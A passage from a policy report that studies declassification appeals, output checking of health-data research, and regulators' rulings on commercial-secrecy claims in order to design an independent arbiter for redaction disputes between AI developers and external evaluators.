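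Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research group, recounts this case and gives totals for the panel's first two decades. Through fiscal 2015, the panel reviewed over 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them (about three in four), including 694 released in full (under 30%). The author often appeals to the panel and admires it, though he also criticises its delays.

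Official figures for fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024) show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. The panel decided 14 public appeals, covering 33 documents:

| Outcome | Documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Released in full | 20 | 140 |
| Released in part | 6 | 258 |
| Kept classified | 7 | 38 |

The panel released at least part of 79% of the documents and all of 61%. But the fully released documents were short and made up only about a third of the pages. Well over half the pages were in the six partly released documents. The figures do not show how much of those 258 pages the public can now read, because a document counts as partly released whether the panel restores one sentence or nearly all of it. The same caution applies to the older total of 1,800.

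Even so, the panel clearly does not simply approve what agencies want. In *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy*, a short piece for the Federation of American Scientists, Aftergood (2009) calls its record astonishing because each release in effect overruled one of the panel's own member agencies. "Each" may be slightly too strong, since records also come from agencies without a seat. But he seems right to explain the releases by the decision moving to people outside the agency where the secret began, who often saw less need for secrecy. According to Unredacted, when the CIA or the Defense Department refuses to release any part of a thirty- or forty-year-old document, the other members often take a more balanced view.

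The panel still sometimes sides with agencies. According to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* page, in 2026 the panel kept three documents entirely secret, including a 1963 telegram about human intelligence sources. It also upheld two CIA refusals to confirm or deny that requested records existed.

### Why reversals do not measure overclassification

The panel reviews documents that somebody asked for, failed to get, and thought worth an appeal, so it sees very few routine decisions. These figures therefore don't show that agencies wrongly classify three documents out of four. Aftergood comes close to that conclusion when he treats the panel's record as a lesson about the often poor quality of routine classification.

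The panel's reversal rate can be the same whether an agency is wrong about few documents or many, because historians and other requesters choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose an agency withholds 10,000 documents, 500 of them without good reason. Historians who know the field well appeal 100 that sound harmless. They are right about 75, and the panel releases those. The reversal rate is 75%, although the agency was wrong about only 5% of its documents. If the agency had no good reason to withhold 5,000 of the documents, and the historians were again right about 75 of the 100 they chose, the reversal rate would still be 75%, but the agency would have been wrong about 50% of its documents.

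In practice, cases are filtered in several stages. Requesters first have to know, or guess, that a document exists. They then decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble, and Unredacted advises against appealing when the agency has cut only a few sentences or a paragraph. The panel's staff turn away appeals that do not qualify. LLRX writes that the panel weighs various factors among those that do, rather than simply taking cases in order of arrival.

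A few people file most of the appeals. LLRX counted 1,195 pending in 2024, of which 820 (69%) came from three people: Allan Johnson, a retired Air Force officer and historian, with 424; William Burr of the National Security Archive, with 269; and the author Peter Pesavento, with 127. (LLRX also gives the total as 1,336 in one place, which would make their share 61%.) Most of the other filers are academics and authors, since journalists can seldom wait for years. The cases therefore reflect the interests of a handful of historians, and LLRX notes that this also narrows the range of issues the panel considers.

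The figures are also hard to interpret because the panel decides whether a document needs protection now. A war plan may have deserved its classification in 1964 and be harmless sixty years later. Its release shows that the agency kept it classified for too long, but the original decision to classify it may have been correct.

Nobody can correct for all this by comparing the appeals with all classification decisions, because nobody has reliable figures for the total. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that ISOO last published a government-wide count for fiscal 2017. Officials that year made 58,501 decisions to classify new information and about 49 million to carry an existing classification into another document. ISOO then stopped publishing the count because agencies' data was so poor. Even if the 2017 figures are far off, the 33 documents the panel reviewed in fiscal 2024 are a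 tiny and unusual sample.

The record does support the narrower conclusion that when knowledgeable outsiders contest a refusal, a different group of officials often finds something in the document that they think the public can see. This may be more useful to anyone designing an arbiter, since an arbiter would also deal only with cuts that somebody contested.

### A queue of about 1,200 appeals

The panel's great weakness is delay. ISOO counted approximately 1,200 pending appeals in fiscal 2024 and over 1,200 in August 2026. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 that did not qualify or that the appellants had withdrawn. At that rate, it would need about 20 years to clear the backlog even if it received no new appeals, and more than 80 years if it had to decide every one. LLRX says the backlog grows every year, but the official figures suggest that it has recently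 stayed about the same size.

The Unredacted post describes two appeals over Navy documents that its author filed in 2010 and that were decided in late 2016. He expected later appeals to take longer, and many have. On August 31, 2026, the panel released 38 documents from the files of Louis Nichols, an aide to the FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, on an appeal whose number dates from 2008. ISOO's blog lists several decisions from March 16, 2026, on appeals numbered between 2012 and 2019. In one, the panel released a translated Soviet military directive from 1977, and in another it released part of an intelligence document about Iraq's weapons programmes.

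Agencies cause much of the delay. ISOO says that more than half of the pending appeals arose because an agency missed a deadline. In those cases the panel may have no reasoned refusal to review, and has to do work that the agency should have done first. LLRX found about 400 appeals in which the panel was still waiting for the agency to send the records, 290 of them from before 2018. The pandemic lengthened the delays because reviewers have to read the most sensitive documents in secure rooms, and many of the buildings were closed.

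An agency loses nothing by being slow, because its documents stay secret while the appeal is pending. A ten-year wait keeps them secret for ten more years, even if the agency's reasons were poor. The panel has no rule that releases a document by default if the agency or the panel takes too long.

White House pressure can speed up the panel's review. In 2022, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress set up to advise the executive branch on releasing historical records, appealed to the panel over a 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings. The 9/11 Commission had compiled the summary from three years of President's Daily Briefs that mentioned Al-Qaida, Osama bin Laden or related topics. According to the Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026), the Board wrote to President Trump in June 2026, and the National Security Council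 then directed the panel to review the summary and other Commission records. The summary came out on September 11, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, along with the Commission's interviews with five former officials.

Four years is quick by the panel's standards. The Board had advantages that a lone historian lacks, including the White House's attention and an executive secretary who holds the same post at the panel. It had also been pressing for the records for nearly two decades. The case suggests that the panel can handle even very sensitive material in a reasonable time when someone powerful makes it a priority.

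### The changes of August 2026

ISOO's notice of August 17 is meant to shorten the queue by sending cases back to agencies. If an agency never answered a request, the panel can vote to return the case, and the agency then gets another year to make its first decision. If the agency failed to answer an internal appeal, it gets another 180 days. In both situations, the agency gets 30 extra days for the paperwork. The cases stay on the panel's list, and the staff will track them.

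This returns the review to the agency responsible for it, and a historian may get her document sooner if the agency finally looks at it. It also gives another year to an agency that ignored the request for the first year, and the notice mentions no penalty for missing the new deadline. LLRX had recommended penalties for agencies that are slow to send records. It also argued that one year is too short for a first review and suggested making requesters wait two years before they can go to the panel.

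The notice also deals with an older complaint that agencies do not learn from being overruled. In 1999 Roslyn Mazer, then the panel's chair, hoped that its rulings would affect many thousands of documents beyond those it reviewed. But the executive order says only that agencies "shall consider" the panel's decisions, and Unredacted found it hard to tell whether the CIA and the Defense Department had changed their habits. LLRX compares the panel to an appeals court whose rulings the lower courts mostly ignore. The same arguments then recur in new appeals, which lengthens the queue.

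Under the notice, agencies must revise their classification guides to match the panel's rulings and apply those rulings to later requests. ISOO says that the panel's staff will ask agencies to confirm that they have done so, and that its inspectors will help to check. The panel will also look for appeals in which one ruling on a category of information could settle several cases. These measures are sensible, but they are only a few months old, and the only account of them comes from ISOO, which runs them. LLRX also suggests that many rulings may depend too much on the particular document to offer much guidance for the next one.

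Precedents are more useful when they include reasons, but the panel has published few reasons for its decisions. According to ACUS's *Review of declassification appeals by ISCAP*, an entry in a database of federal adjudication, the panel posts the document itself when it releases something, but only a notice when it upholds a refusal. The notice for the 1963 telegram, for example, names the legal exemption that applied, but a researcher could not learn from it how to argue the next case. ISOO promises that future rulings will give agencies thorough directions on how to change their guides. That would be an improvement, although giving agencies directions is not quite the same as explaining the rulings to the public.

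### What an arbiter for AI reports could borrow

The panel's best feature is that people other than the secret's owner make the decision. Its members work for departments that classify a great deal themselves, yet they release at least part of most documents they review. An arbiter who took confidentiality seriously but had no stake in the particular report might treat a developer's trade secrets similarly.

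Majority voting would also suit an arbiter for AI disputes. On the US panel, it lets the Defense Department or the CIA explain a danger that others may have missed, and vote, without being able to block the result. An AI developer could have a similar role. Small details of the voting rules can affect the outcome, such as the rule on abstentions, under which a US panel member who abstains because they are unsure in effect votes for secrecy.

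The panel can also declassify one paragraph of a document and keep the next one classified. In March 2026 it released part of a document about Project Greek Island that contained photographs, blueprints and reports on the sites officials had surveyed for the project. An arbiter for AI reports would be of little use without the power to release part of a report, because most disputes would be about single figures or sentences.

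Other features depend on the panel's place inside the government. A State Department official who reads a CIA cable does not work for a CIA competitor. But the people who know best whether a training method is really secret often work for rival AI companies, and a developer could not safely show them the method. An arbiter would therefore have to recruit its members elsewhere.

The age of the records makes the panel's job easier. If it releases a telegram from 1963 by mistake, the harm is probably limited, and a historian can tolerate a long wait. A mistaken release or a slow ruling would do much more harm with a report on a current AI model, and the panel's procedure doesn't show how to decide quickly.

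The secrets also belong to the state, so no private owner loses anything when the panel releases a document. The President has authority over both the panel and the agency that wants to keep the document secret, so he can enforce the panel's ruling or overturn it. A developer, by contrast, owns its trade secrets, and no one has similar authority over both the developer and the evaluator. An arbiter's power over them would have to come from a contract or a law.

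An embedded evaluator is more like an insider than a historian. Both the evaluator and the insider have read the material and know exactly what they want to publish, while a historian has to guess what was redacted. Insiders must usually submit their manuscripts to the government before publication, under the nondisclosure agreements they signed, and the bylaws bar the panel from hearing an insider's challenge over information that has been through that review. In thirty years of appeals, the panel has therefore had few chances to rule on a dispute like METR's with Anthropic in November, in which the author has already seen the confidential material and has a report waiting to be published.

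## How secure research environments separate output checkers from data owners

Researchers who study confidential medical, tax or census records are in a similar position to an embedded evaluator. They work inside a system that belongs to someone else, called a secure (or trusted) research environment, and they need permission to take their findings out. A result may leave only after a trained reviewer, called an output checker, decides it is safe to release. The data owner is the organisation legally responsible for the records, such as a health service or a statistics office.

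Output checkers usually decide within days, while an appeal to the US classification panel can take more than a decade. They would be a promising model for an arbiter of AI evaluation disputes if they were independent of the data owner, but their independence varies a good deal between environments.

### What makes an output safe

Many secure environments follow a set of principles called the Five Safes. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), which came out of a British project on output checking, describes them as follows:

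| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safe people | Researchers have training and accreditation |
| Safe projects | The research is ethical and clearly benefits the public |
| Safe settings | The service controls the place or system in which researchers use the data |
| Safe data | Researchers see only records without names or other direct identifiers |
| Safe outputs | Someone checks every result to make sure it identifies nobody |

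According to the statement, outputs pose the lowest risk of the five. This is presumably partly because the other safeguards have already removed much of the risk by the time a result reaches a checker.

Secure research environments differ in how much output they check. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistics office Eurostat, found that France, Germany and the UK checked all outputs, while Sweden and the European Central Bank trusted researchers to check their own. Denmark checked everything from inexperienced researchers and a random selection from the rest. Anthropic's approval rule for new evaluators is similar to Denmark's approach.

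### From a researcher's request to release

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs OpenSAFELY, a service for analysing the health records of NHS patients in England. Suppose a researcher there wants to publish a table of heart disease by age. She never sees the raw records. She runs her analysis, looks at the table on a secure server, removes any small counts and rounds the others. She then fills in a form explaining what each file shows and how she has protected patients.

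The service assigns two checkers, who work independently. *The Opensafely Output Checking Service*, from the Bennett Institute, describes the three grades they can give each file. They approve it if it is safe, and approve it "subject to change" if the researcher can fix the problem and resubmit. They reject it if it is a type of result that may never leave the secure environment, such as figures for a single GP practice. Once both have approved a file, a checker releases it to a site where the researcher's team can download it.

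The researcher is the first person responsible for safety, and the checkers decide whether results can be released. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for data services, describes two other roles. The data service decides how checking works and how much risk to accept, and outside organisations, including data owners, may set their own thresholds or ask to see results before release. The guide recommends that checkers explain each rejection and be free to approve part of a request. It warns against expecting them to edit the results, because researchers might start treating them as editors.

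OpenSAFELY's checkers are researchers who use the platform themselves. In 2023 the core team was a dozen people from the Bennett Institute, with others from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the University of Bristol. All platform users take a course in handling confidential data. Specialists at the University of the West of England give checkers a further course, which includes how to respond to a researcher who is unhappy about a rejection. Checkers must then pass an assessment in which they review sample requests and answer an essay question.

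Like the researchers, the checkers have no direct access to the raw data. They see the same results as the researchers, plus the researchers' explanation. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that the checkers have dealt with most requests in under seven days and that most checks take less than 30 minutes.

This suggests that a reviewer can decide many cases quickly without seeing everything, but only if the applicant explains them well. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* attributes about 25% of rejections to missing context and about 10% to missing underlying data. If arbitration works similarly, the authority that Kalkar and colleagues propose would often have to ask for more than selected parts of an evaluation.

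### Subtracting one safe table from another

Suppose a table shows that 120 patients in a region's hospitals had a certain complication. A second table, which leaves out one small hospital, shows 117. Neither number is small, so a checker who looked at each table separately would probably approve both. But anyone can subtract the second number from the first and learn that three patients at the small hospital had the complication. Someone who knows a little about the patients there might be able to identify them.

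Rounding to the nearest five hides the exact number. The first total stays at 120 and the second becomes 115. The true totals could be anywhere from 118 to 122 and from 113 to 117, so a reader can still work out that the missing hospital had between one and nine cases.

Suppression means withholding a number. Here the researcher could drop the second table, or keep it and leave out a larger neighbouring hospital as well. If that hospital had 20 cases, the second table would report 97, and subtraction would reveal only that the two hospitals had 23 cases between them. This protects the three patients and keeps the table useful for most purposes.

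OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* tells researchers to remove any count of seven or fewer and then round the others to the nearest five. The threshold used to be five, which turned out to be too low in combination with rounding because a published "5" could only mean six or seven. Under the current rule, the lowest count a reader can see is 10, which could mean anything from 8 to 12.

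A checker can only look for subtractions she knows about. In the Eurostat report, Green and colleagues call the problem unsolvable in theory, because any past or future result could be the other half of the subtraction. Comparing a new table with each of 1,000 earlier ones takes 1,000 checks, with every pair of them about half a million, and with every group of three about 166 million. Each service therefore has to decide what is reasonable to check, such as the same researcher's recent results.

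### Fixed thresholds and checkers' judgement

A fixed threshold is quick to apply and treats everyone equally, but the number is somewhat arbitrary. OpenSAFELY would let a researcher publish a count of eight, rounded to 10, but UK LLC, which holds data from long-running studies of the British population, would block it. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* sets the minimum at 10 and doesn't allow zeros either.

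Thresholds also miss some disclosures and block some harmless results. A report that every student in a survey had tried cannabis reveals something about each of them, however many there were. A service could ban figures of 0% and 100%, but this would also block the unsurprising finding that no 16-year-old has a degree. Researchers could also get round the ban, by accident or on purpose. The Eurostat report gives the example of replacing "0% of this group had a college education" with the statement that 37% left school without qualifications and 63% had school qualifications but nothing higher. The second version reveals the same fact, but a checker is much less likely to notice.

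Most UK environments therefore let checkers use judgement. Checkers start from a simple threshold, but a researcher can ask for an exception if the result is safe and important to her work, and she rarely makes such requests. If she asks too often, the checkers can refuse even a safe result. This keeps the number of difficult cases manageable, and an arbiter for AI evaluations might need a similar rule to discourage a developer from contesting every paragraph.

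Checkers who use their judgement may have an incentive to protect too much, as Green and colleagues point out in their guide. Officials who classify documents have the same incentive. Strict rules do not entirely remove checkers' discretion. The guide reports that all the services with strict rules make informal exceptions.

### The bottleneck of two-person review

Having two people check each result is standard practice, but it is slow. According to SACRO, some facilities take ten days to clear a result, though checking one should take only minutes. OpenSAFELY's figures show a similar gap between checking time and researchers' waiting time, so most of the delay must come from queues and messages going back and forth.

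The SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) project built a tool to reduce the queue for output checking. A researcher makes a table with the tool's command instead of her usual one, and the tool checks the table against the service's limits. If a cell fails, she can let the tool suppress it or request an exception. A human checker then sees the table with the risky cells highlighted and decides whether to release it.

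*Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes a test at the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland. Staff ran the tool on files from past projects and compared its results with those of human checkers. They found it as accurate as a person and planned to build it into their process. This is encouraging, but the case study gives no error rates and does not say how many files staff tried or how difficult they were.

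Other services have been cautious. DARE UK's *Early Adopters* describes a trial at the Office for National Statistics, where two people still had to review every output by hand. The trial team found early on that the tool's versions for the statistics packages Stata and R had compatibility problems, according to DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer*.

SACRO's signatories want to keep people involved and services to measure the error rates of both people and software. These rates would help show whether a second human checker is worth the cost. In their guide, Green and colleagues note that a second checker who sees only results the first has passed may become overconfident. They suggest that software could eventually replace one of the two checkers for simple outputs.

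### Who has the last word

A researcher may need permission twice, first to take a result out of the environment and then to publish a paper about it. The checkers decide only the first. Three British services divide these powers differently:

| | OpenSAFELY | UK LLC | North East and North Cumbria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | NHS England | UK LLC, with extra terms from data owners | The regional NHS body that controls the data, with extra terms from data providers |
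| Who checks the results | Two trained users of the platform | Two members of a contracted team | One reviewer, or two for very sensitive data |
| Appeal against the checkers | None described in its output policy | None described; findings are binding | A different reviewer gives a second opinion |
| Control over the paper | A government department must approve it | Researchers must share it before submission | Review only if the access agreement requires it |

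UK LLC comes closest to real separation. *UK LLC Output Review Policy* (Evans, 2023) explains that UK LLC's own data team at the University of Bristol first checks that a result fits the approved project and the data owners' terms. A team from SAIL Databank at Swansea University then decides whether the result is safe. Two members review it independently and aim to complete an initial review within two working days. But UK LLC hires this team, Swansea University helps operate UK LLC, and the team must apply any special terms a data owner has set. UK LLC also requires researchers to share all papers with it before submitting them (UK LLC, 2024).

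OpenSAFELY's checkers have less power than they appear to. Under its *Permitted Outputs Policy*, NHS England decides what types of results may leave, and the checkers apply its rules. A paper that uses the released results needs separate approval. Two members of the Bennett Institute first review the paper under the *Publication of results policy*, updated in March 2026. The project's leader must respond to their suggestions but can decline to make any changes. The paper then goes to the Department of Health and Social Care for formal approval, so the department has the final say over research that may reflect badly on health services and policies it is responsible for.

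Family doctors set this second review as a condition when OpenSAFELY started during the Covid-19 pandemic. Mehrkar (2024), in *Clinical Data Publication, Advisory and Support Team (Clinical DATAPAST)*, writes that their representatives wanted doctors to comment on each paper before NHS England decided whether to approve it. The advisers could ask whether a criticism of a service was justified and whether its wording might needlessly worry patients or staff, but they could only advise. Mehrkar states that the process "does not censor content", including evidence of poor care.

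Mehrkar, a doctor and one of OpenSAFELY's directors, had been giving this advice largely by himself. He warned that he had a conflict of interest because he worked closely with the doctors' representatives. Other staff at the Bennett Institute might be too kind to colleagues' projects or too worried about the platform's reputation. He proposed a group of independent clinicians, to start in April 2025. The March 2026 policy still describes review by the institute's staff as an interim arrangement, so setting up an independent body can evidently take a long time even when the people in charge want one.

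One part of the 2024 plan would be useful for AI reports. OpenSAFELY's *The Clinical DATAPAST Function* says the service would publish the advisers' comments and the authors' replies, whatever NHS England decided about the paper. If METR and Redwood Research had published OpenAI's comments on their draft, readers could have seen which changes of emphasis OpenAI asked for. A developer might object that its comments contain secrets, but the service dealt with a similar problem by telling advisers not to copy tables or large amounts of text into theirs.

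The plan also shows that an extra approval can add weeks. Advisers expected to take two to four weeks and NHS England typically took up to two more, compared with less than a week for most output checks.

In some other environments, the organisation responsible for the data also does the checking. The manager of the Eurostat centre described in the 2020 report applied the guidelines and released or rejected each result. Genomics England clears data from its genomic library for release and reviews the publications that use it.

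Green and colleagues' guide advises data services to find out why a data owner wants to see results. The owner may be worried about confidentiality, misuse of the data or "concerning findings". The guide recommends making the owner's review advisory wherever possible, so that the service can override an objection. If the owner insists on a veto because it knows something the checkers don't, the guide suggests training the checkers in that knowledge. An AI developer could similarly explain to an arbiter what rivals would learn from a passage, without getting a vote on whether to publish it.

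The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, gives more of this power to public bodies. Hospitals and other data holders must make certain data available, but a health data access body decides whether a researcher may use it. The access body must also check that researchers download only non-personal data from the secure environment. A data holder can point out trade secrets in its data, and the access body then decides what protection they need. Most of the rules on research use will apply only from March 2029, so it is too early to tell how well this division works.

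### Appeals against a checker's decision

Health Data Research UK, a national institute for research on health data, thinks researchers should be able to challenge a refusal. Its *SAFE Outputs* includes the principle that environments must have a system for deciding on requests to release data, "including providing an appeals process", but does not specify who should hear an appeal or how quickly.

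*Disclosure Control, Output Checking and Release Policy* (Ball, 2025) lets researchers in the NHS environment for North East and North Cumbria appeal a decision by emailing the service, and a different reviewer then gives a second opinion. The policy sets no deadline for this and does not require the second reviewer to come from outside the service. Since one person checks most results there, an appeal mainly gives the researcher the second check that OpenSAFELY and UK LLC provide from the start.

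DARS, the NHS service that handles requests for access to data, has a more elaborate appeals procedure. Applicants have three months to appeal to a panel. If the panel rejects the appeal, a second panel checks whether the first considered all the relevant evidence. The procedure covers decisions about who may use the data, not what they may take out afterwards.

Figures on how often researchers appeal against output checkers' decisions, or how often they win, are hard to find. Most disagreements probably never reach an appeal. A researcher can usually change the table and resubmit it, or ask for an exception. Staff told the SACRO project that exceptions came up either most weeks or every few weeks. The guide for data services encourages checkers to phone researchers to sort out problems. These informal methods work well when both sides want a useful table that identifies nobody. They would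 probably work less well between an evaluator and a developer who disagreed about whether the public should see a finding at all.

### Statistics about patients and prose about companies

An output checker mainly assesses whether a result could identify a person, and counting the people the result is based on often provides much of the answer. No similar count shows whether a result reveals a trade secret. The amount of compute a developer used for training identifies nobody, so it would pass any privacy threshold, however useful it was to a competitor.

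Output checkers also have little experience with prose. Green and colleagues found few guidelines for checking qualitative research, and they recommend submitting only the statistics instead of whole papers. The North East and North Cumbria service does not let researchers take out free-text summaries or trained AI models. A report by an embedded evaluator may rely heavily on interviews, internal documents and descriptions of how a system works, so a similar ban would remove much of its value.

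The subtraction problem does carry over to AI reports. Suppose a developer redacts the finding that its monitor missed one type of action in eight of ten trials, but leaves in the figures showing that the monitor missed 20 of 100 actions overall and 12 of the 90 actions of other types. A reader can recover the redacted figure by subtraction. Output checkers are good at spotting this, and they might usefully screen AI reports before an arbiter considers the harder questions.

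The biggest difference between research environments and AI evaluation is whom secrecy protects. Privacy rules mainly protect patients, who have no stake in whether a study makes a hospital look good. A checker can therefore approve the release of a hospital's poor survival rate because the figure covers enough patients, without considering the hospital's reputation. AI developers often ask for redactions to protect themselves, so an arbiter could not ignore their motives in the same way.

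Even in health research, the rules protect doctors as well as patients. OpenSAFELY's researchers may not release results that identify a doctor or GP practice, and they may not use the data to judge practices' performance without the agreement of the doctors' union, the British Medical Association. There may be good reasons for this, since doctors might otherwise have refused to let researchers use the records. But the rules require even a checker with no stake in the result to block a table showing that a particular practice gives poor care. An AI developer with enough influence over an independent arbiter's rules could get the same protection.

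## How outsiders judge companies' claims of commercial secrecy

AI developers usually worry most about competitors, but neither the US classification panel nor output checkers have much practice judging what a rival could gain from a passage.

Two regulators routinely judge companies' claims of commercial secrecy. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) decides what drug companies may redact from the trial reports it publishes, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether chemical companies may keep facts about their products confidential. A dispute from 2000 over an HIV treatment went to private arbitration instead. A contract between an AI developer and an evaluator could also provide for arbitration.

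### Redactions in drug trial reports

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU submits its trial reports to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA publishes these reports under Policy 0070, which it adopted in 2014. In the first year they averaged about 24,000 pages per application. EMA suspended the policy in December 2018, when Brexit forced it to leave London, but kept publishing data on Covid-19 medicines and restarted it more widely in September 2023. Since May 2025 the policy has covered nearly all new applications except those for generics and similar copies.

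Companies may ask EMA to redact commercially confidential information. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) defines this as information that is not publicly available and whose disclosure "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. BioPharm International's *EMA Responds to Questions about Confidential Information* quotes the agency as saying that no agreed or binding definition exists. According to its web page *Clinical data publication*, EMA presumes that trial data is not confidential, so a company has to argue for each exception.

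EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025) sets out the current procedure. EMA emails the company a list of the documents it expects to publish, and the company has 14 days to object to any of them. The company then marks its proposed redactions in a copy of the reports and fills in a justification table, which identifies each passage by page and section and explains why it should stay secret. For a new medicine, this package is due within 30 days after EMA's scientific committee gives its opinion on whether to approve the product.

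Suppose a company wants to cut the exact recipe of a tablet, the name of a laboratory test, and a paragraph explaining why many patients dropped out of the trial. It could argue that a rival would save months of work by copying the recipe, and EMA might well accept that if nobody has published the recipe. The company would struggle to justify cutting the name of the test if it appears in a journal article. The paragraph about dropouts might embarrass the company and hurt its sales, but doctors need it to judge the medicine. In the webinar slides *Policy 0070 relaunch*, Quigley (2023) told companies to explain precisely how disclosure would harm them and to avoid redacting entire paragraphs or pages.

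Staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assess what a company proposes to redact as commercially confidential and send it their conclusions in a letter. A company can also submit sample pages beforehand to find out how EMA is likely to rule, so that it doesn't repeat the same weak justification across dozens of documents. EMA comments on a company's method of protecting patients' privacy but does not formally approve it, so its control is stricter over claims of commercial secrecy.

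The company then prepares the final redacted version, and EMA publishes it within 120 days of the committee's opinion. That version needs careful checking. In the first year, the final packages companies sent for 19 of 54 applications were unfit for publication, in some cases because the companies had not applied EMA's redaction rulings correctly. One company supplied a file in which readers could see through a redaction. A member of the public noticed the day after publication, and EMA took the documents down within hours.

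A company that loses can ask the EU's General Court to annul EMA's decision and to grant interim relief, which would keep the passages secret while the case continues. If it seeks interim relief, EMA publishes the reports with the disputed redactions in place, and the company lists each redaction by page and line. Once the court rules on that request, EMA replaces this version with one that follows the ruling. This lets readers use the rest of the reports while a judge considers the disputed passages. An AI evaluator could similarly publish the undisputed parts of a report while an arbiter considered the rest.

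EMA does not publish its rulings on redactions, and it tells companies to leave the justification tables out of the published package. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it treats companies consistently. EMA reassesses the redactions if a company submits the same document again for another application, because information can lose its commercial value or become public.

### Three in four proposals rejected

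In the policy's first year, companies proposed 454 commercial redactions and EMA accepted 24% of them. It could give more than one reason for rejecting a proposal:

| Reason for rejection | Number of the 345 rejected proposals |
|---|---|
| The company had not justified it sufficiently | 216 |
| The information was already public | 172 |
| The information had no innovative feature | 61 |
| Public interest | 57 |
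| The justification was irrelevant | 50 |

Half of the rejected proposals concerned information that was already public. EMA concluded that companies were not routinely checking for this before they applied. The 216 rejections for insufficient justification are harder to interpret, since some may have concerned real secrets that the company explained badly. The total also counts the same fact once for each document in which a company wanted to redact it, so one weak argument could produce several rejections.

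Of the 109 proposals EMA accepted, 39 concerned the quantities of ingredients in a product, 24 concerned detailed laboratory methods, and 18 concerned future development plans. A competitor could plausibly use all of this information, and few readers would need it to judge whether a medicine works.

The accepted redactions affected 134 of about 1.3 million published pages, or 0.01%. Quigley gives the same percentage for the Covid-19 data published in 2022, with redactions on 21 of 206,771 pages. By then, companies proposed commercial redactions in 7 of 46 applications (15%), down from 28 of 54 (52%) in the first year. They may have learned which arguments EMA rejects, although public pressure for openness about Covid-19 medicines could also explain the fall.

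An arbiter for AI reports should expect to accept a larger share of companies' secrecy claims than the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does for clinical trial reports. Trial reports consist mostly of results, which EMA presumes are not secret. A report on how quickly a developer is improving its models would contain much more that a rival could use.

Companies have reason to fear that rivals will study a published report, although most of the redactions they propose are unreasonable. EMA surveyed users of its website in 2017, and 62% of the 131 respondents worked in or for the pharmaceutical industry. Some said they used the data to follow competitors' activities.

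### Confidentiality claims for chemicals

US chemical companies that send the EPA information about their products under the Toxic Substances Control Act can claim that some of it is confidential. Congress tightened the rules in 2016. Under section 14(c) of the Act, a company must state that it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that no other federal law requires its disclosure. It must also have a reasonable basis for believing that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that others could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering. This last condition would be useful in AI because competitors can learn a lot about a released model by querying it.

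EPA checks only some claims. According to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, it must review every claim to keep secret the exact identity of a chemical already on the market, and a representative sample of at least 25% of the other claims subject to review. It has 90 days for each review. If EPA approves a claim for a chemical's identity, it assigns the chemical a unique code and publishes the code with a generic name, so the public can refer to the chemical without learning exactly what it is.

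Between June 2016 and April 2025, EPA made final rulings in 10,693 cases. It approved every claim it reviewed in 61% of them, denied every claim in 28%, and split its decision in 11%. Companies did much better than they had with EMA, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because EPA counts cases, which can contain several claims, and often rules on the identity of a product, which is more likely to be a real secret than a trial result is.

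EPA's denial rate has also risen, from about 1% to 28%. National Law Review's *EPA publishes TSCA CBI review statistics* covers the first three years, when EPA approved 523 cases and denied 5. In August 2021, EPA began counting some submissions as several cases, so the early and later figures are not strictly comparable, but this change seems unlikely to account for the rise. An arbiter's first year of rulings might be a poor guide to how strict it would later be.

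The Act requires EPA to publish its rulings, but the published reasons have not always been informative. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, found that EPA had explained 608 of its 609 full approvals with the same sentence, which stated only that the submission met the legal requirements and that its "substantiation adequately supported all CBI [confidential business information] claims." A company or critic could learn almost nothing from this about how EPA distinguishes valid claims from invalid ones. EPA also says it treats an earlier ruling as only one factor and judges each claim in the context of its own submission.

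The size of EPA's queue is unclear. EPA reports that 25,027 cases are subject to review and that it has finished 17,507, which would leave 7,520. Yet it lists 17,364 as still under review. EPA has fallen behind on one large task, reviewing older claims about chemicals still in use, and has extended the deadline from February 2024 to February 2026.

If EPA denies a claim, it must give the company its reasons in writing, and a 30-day notice period then begins. According to EPA's guidance, the company can appeal to a US District Court. EPA doesn't make a chemical's identity public until the time for appeal has passed. The company can therefore try to prevent an irreversible disclosure, but it has to act quickly and defend its claim before a judge.

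Most approved claims also expire after ten years unless the company renews them. The first group under the 2016 rules began to expire in June 2026, according to National Law Review. Ten years would be far too long for most facts about an AI model, but with an expiry date, the company has to justify continued secrecy and no outsider has to ask for the information again.

### The arbitration over Remune

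In September 1995 the Immune Response Corporation, a Californian biotechnology company, signed agreements for a trial of Remune, a treatment made from inactivated HIV. James Kahn of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), led the study, and Stephen Lagakos of Harvard was its statistician. The trial enrolled 2,527 patients at 77 medical centres. It ended early, in May 1999, after an independent monitoring board found no sign that Remune helped patients.

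The most detailed account of what followed is *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000), published by UCSF, one of the parties. The study protocol assigned the data analysis to the researchers. In January 2000 the company told them its own consultant would do the analysis instead, and later offered them the final data only in return for a veto over publications. The researchers refused and wrote their paper from the interim data, which they estimated included 95% of the confirmed cases of disease progression.

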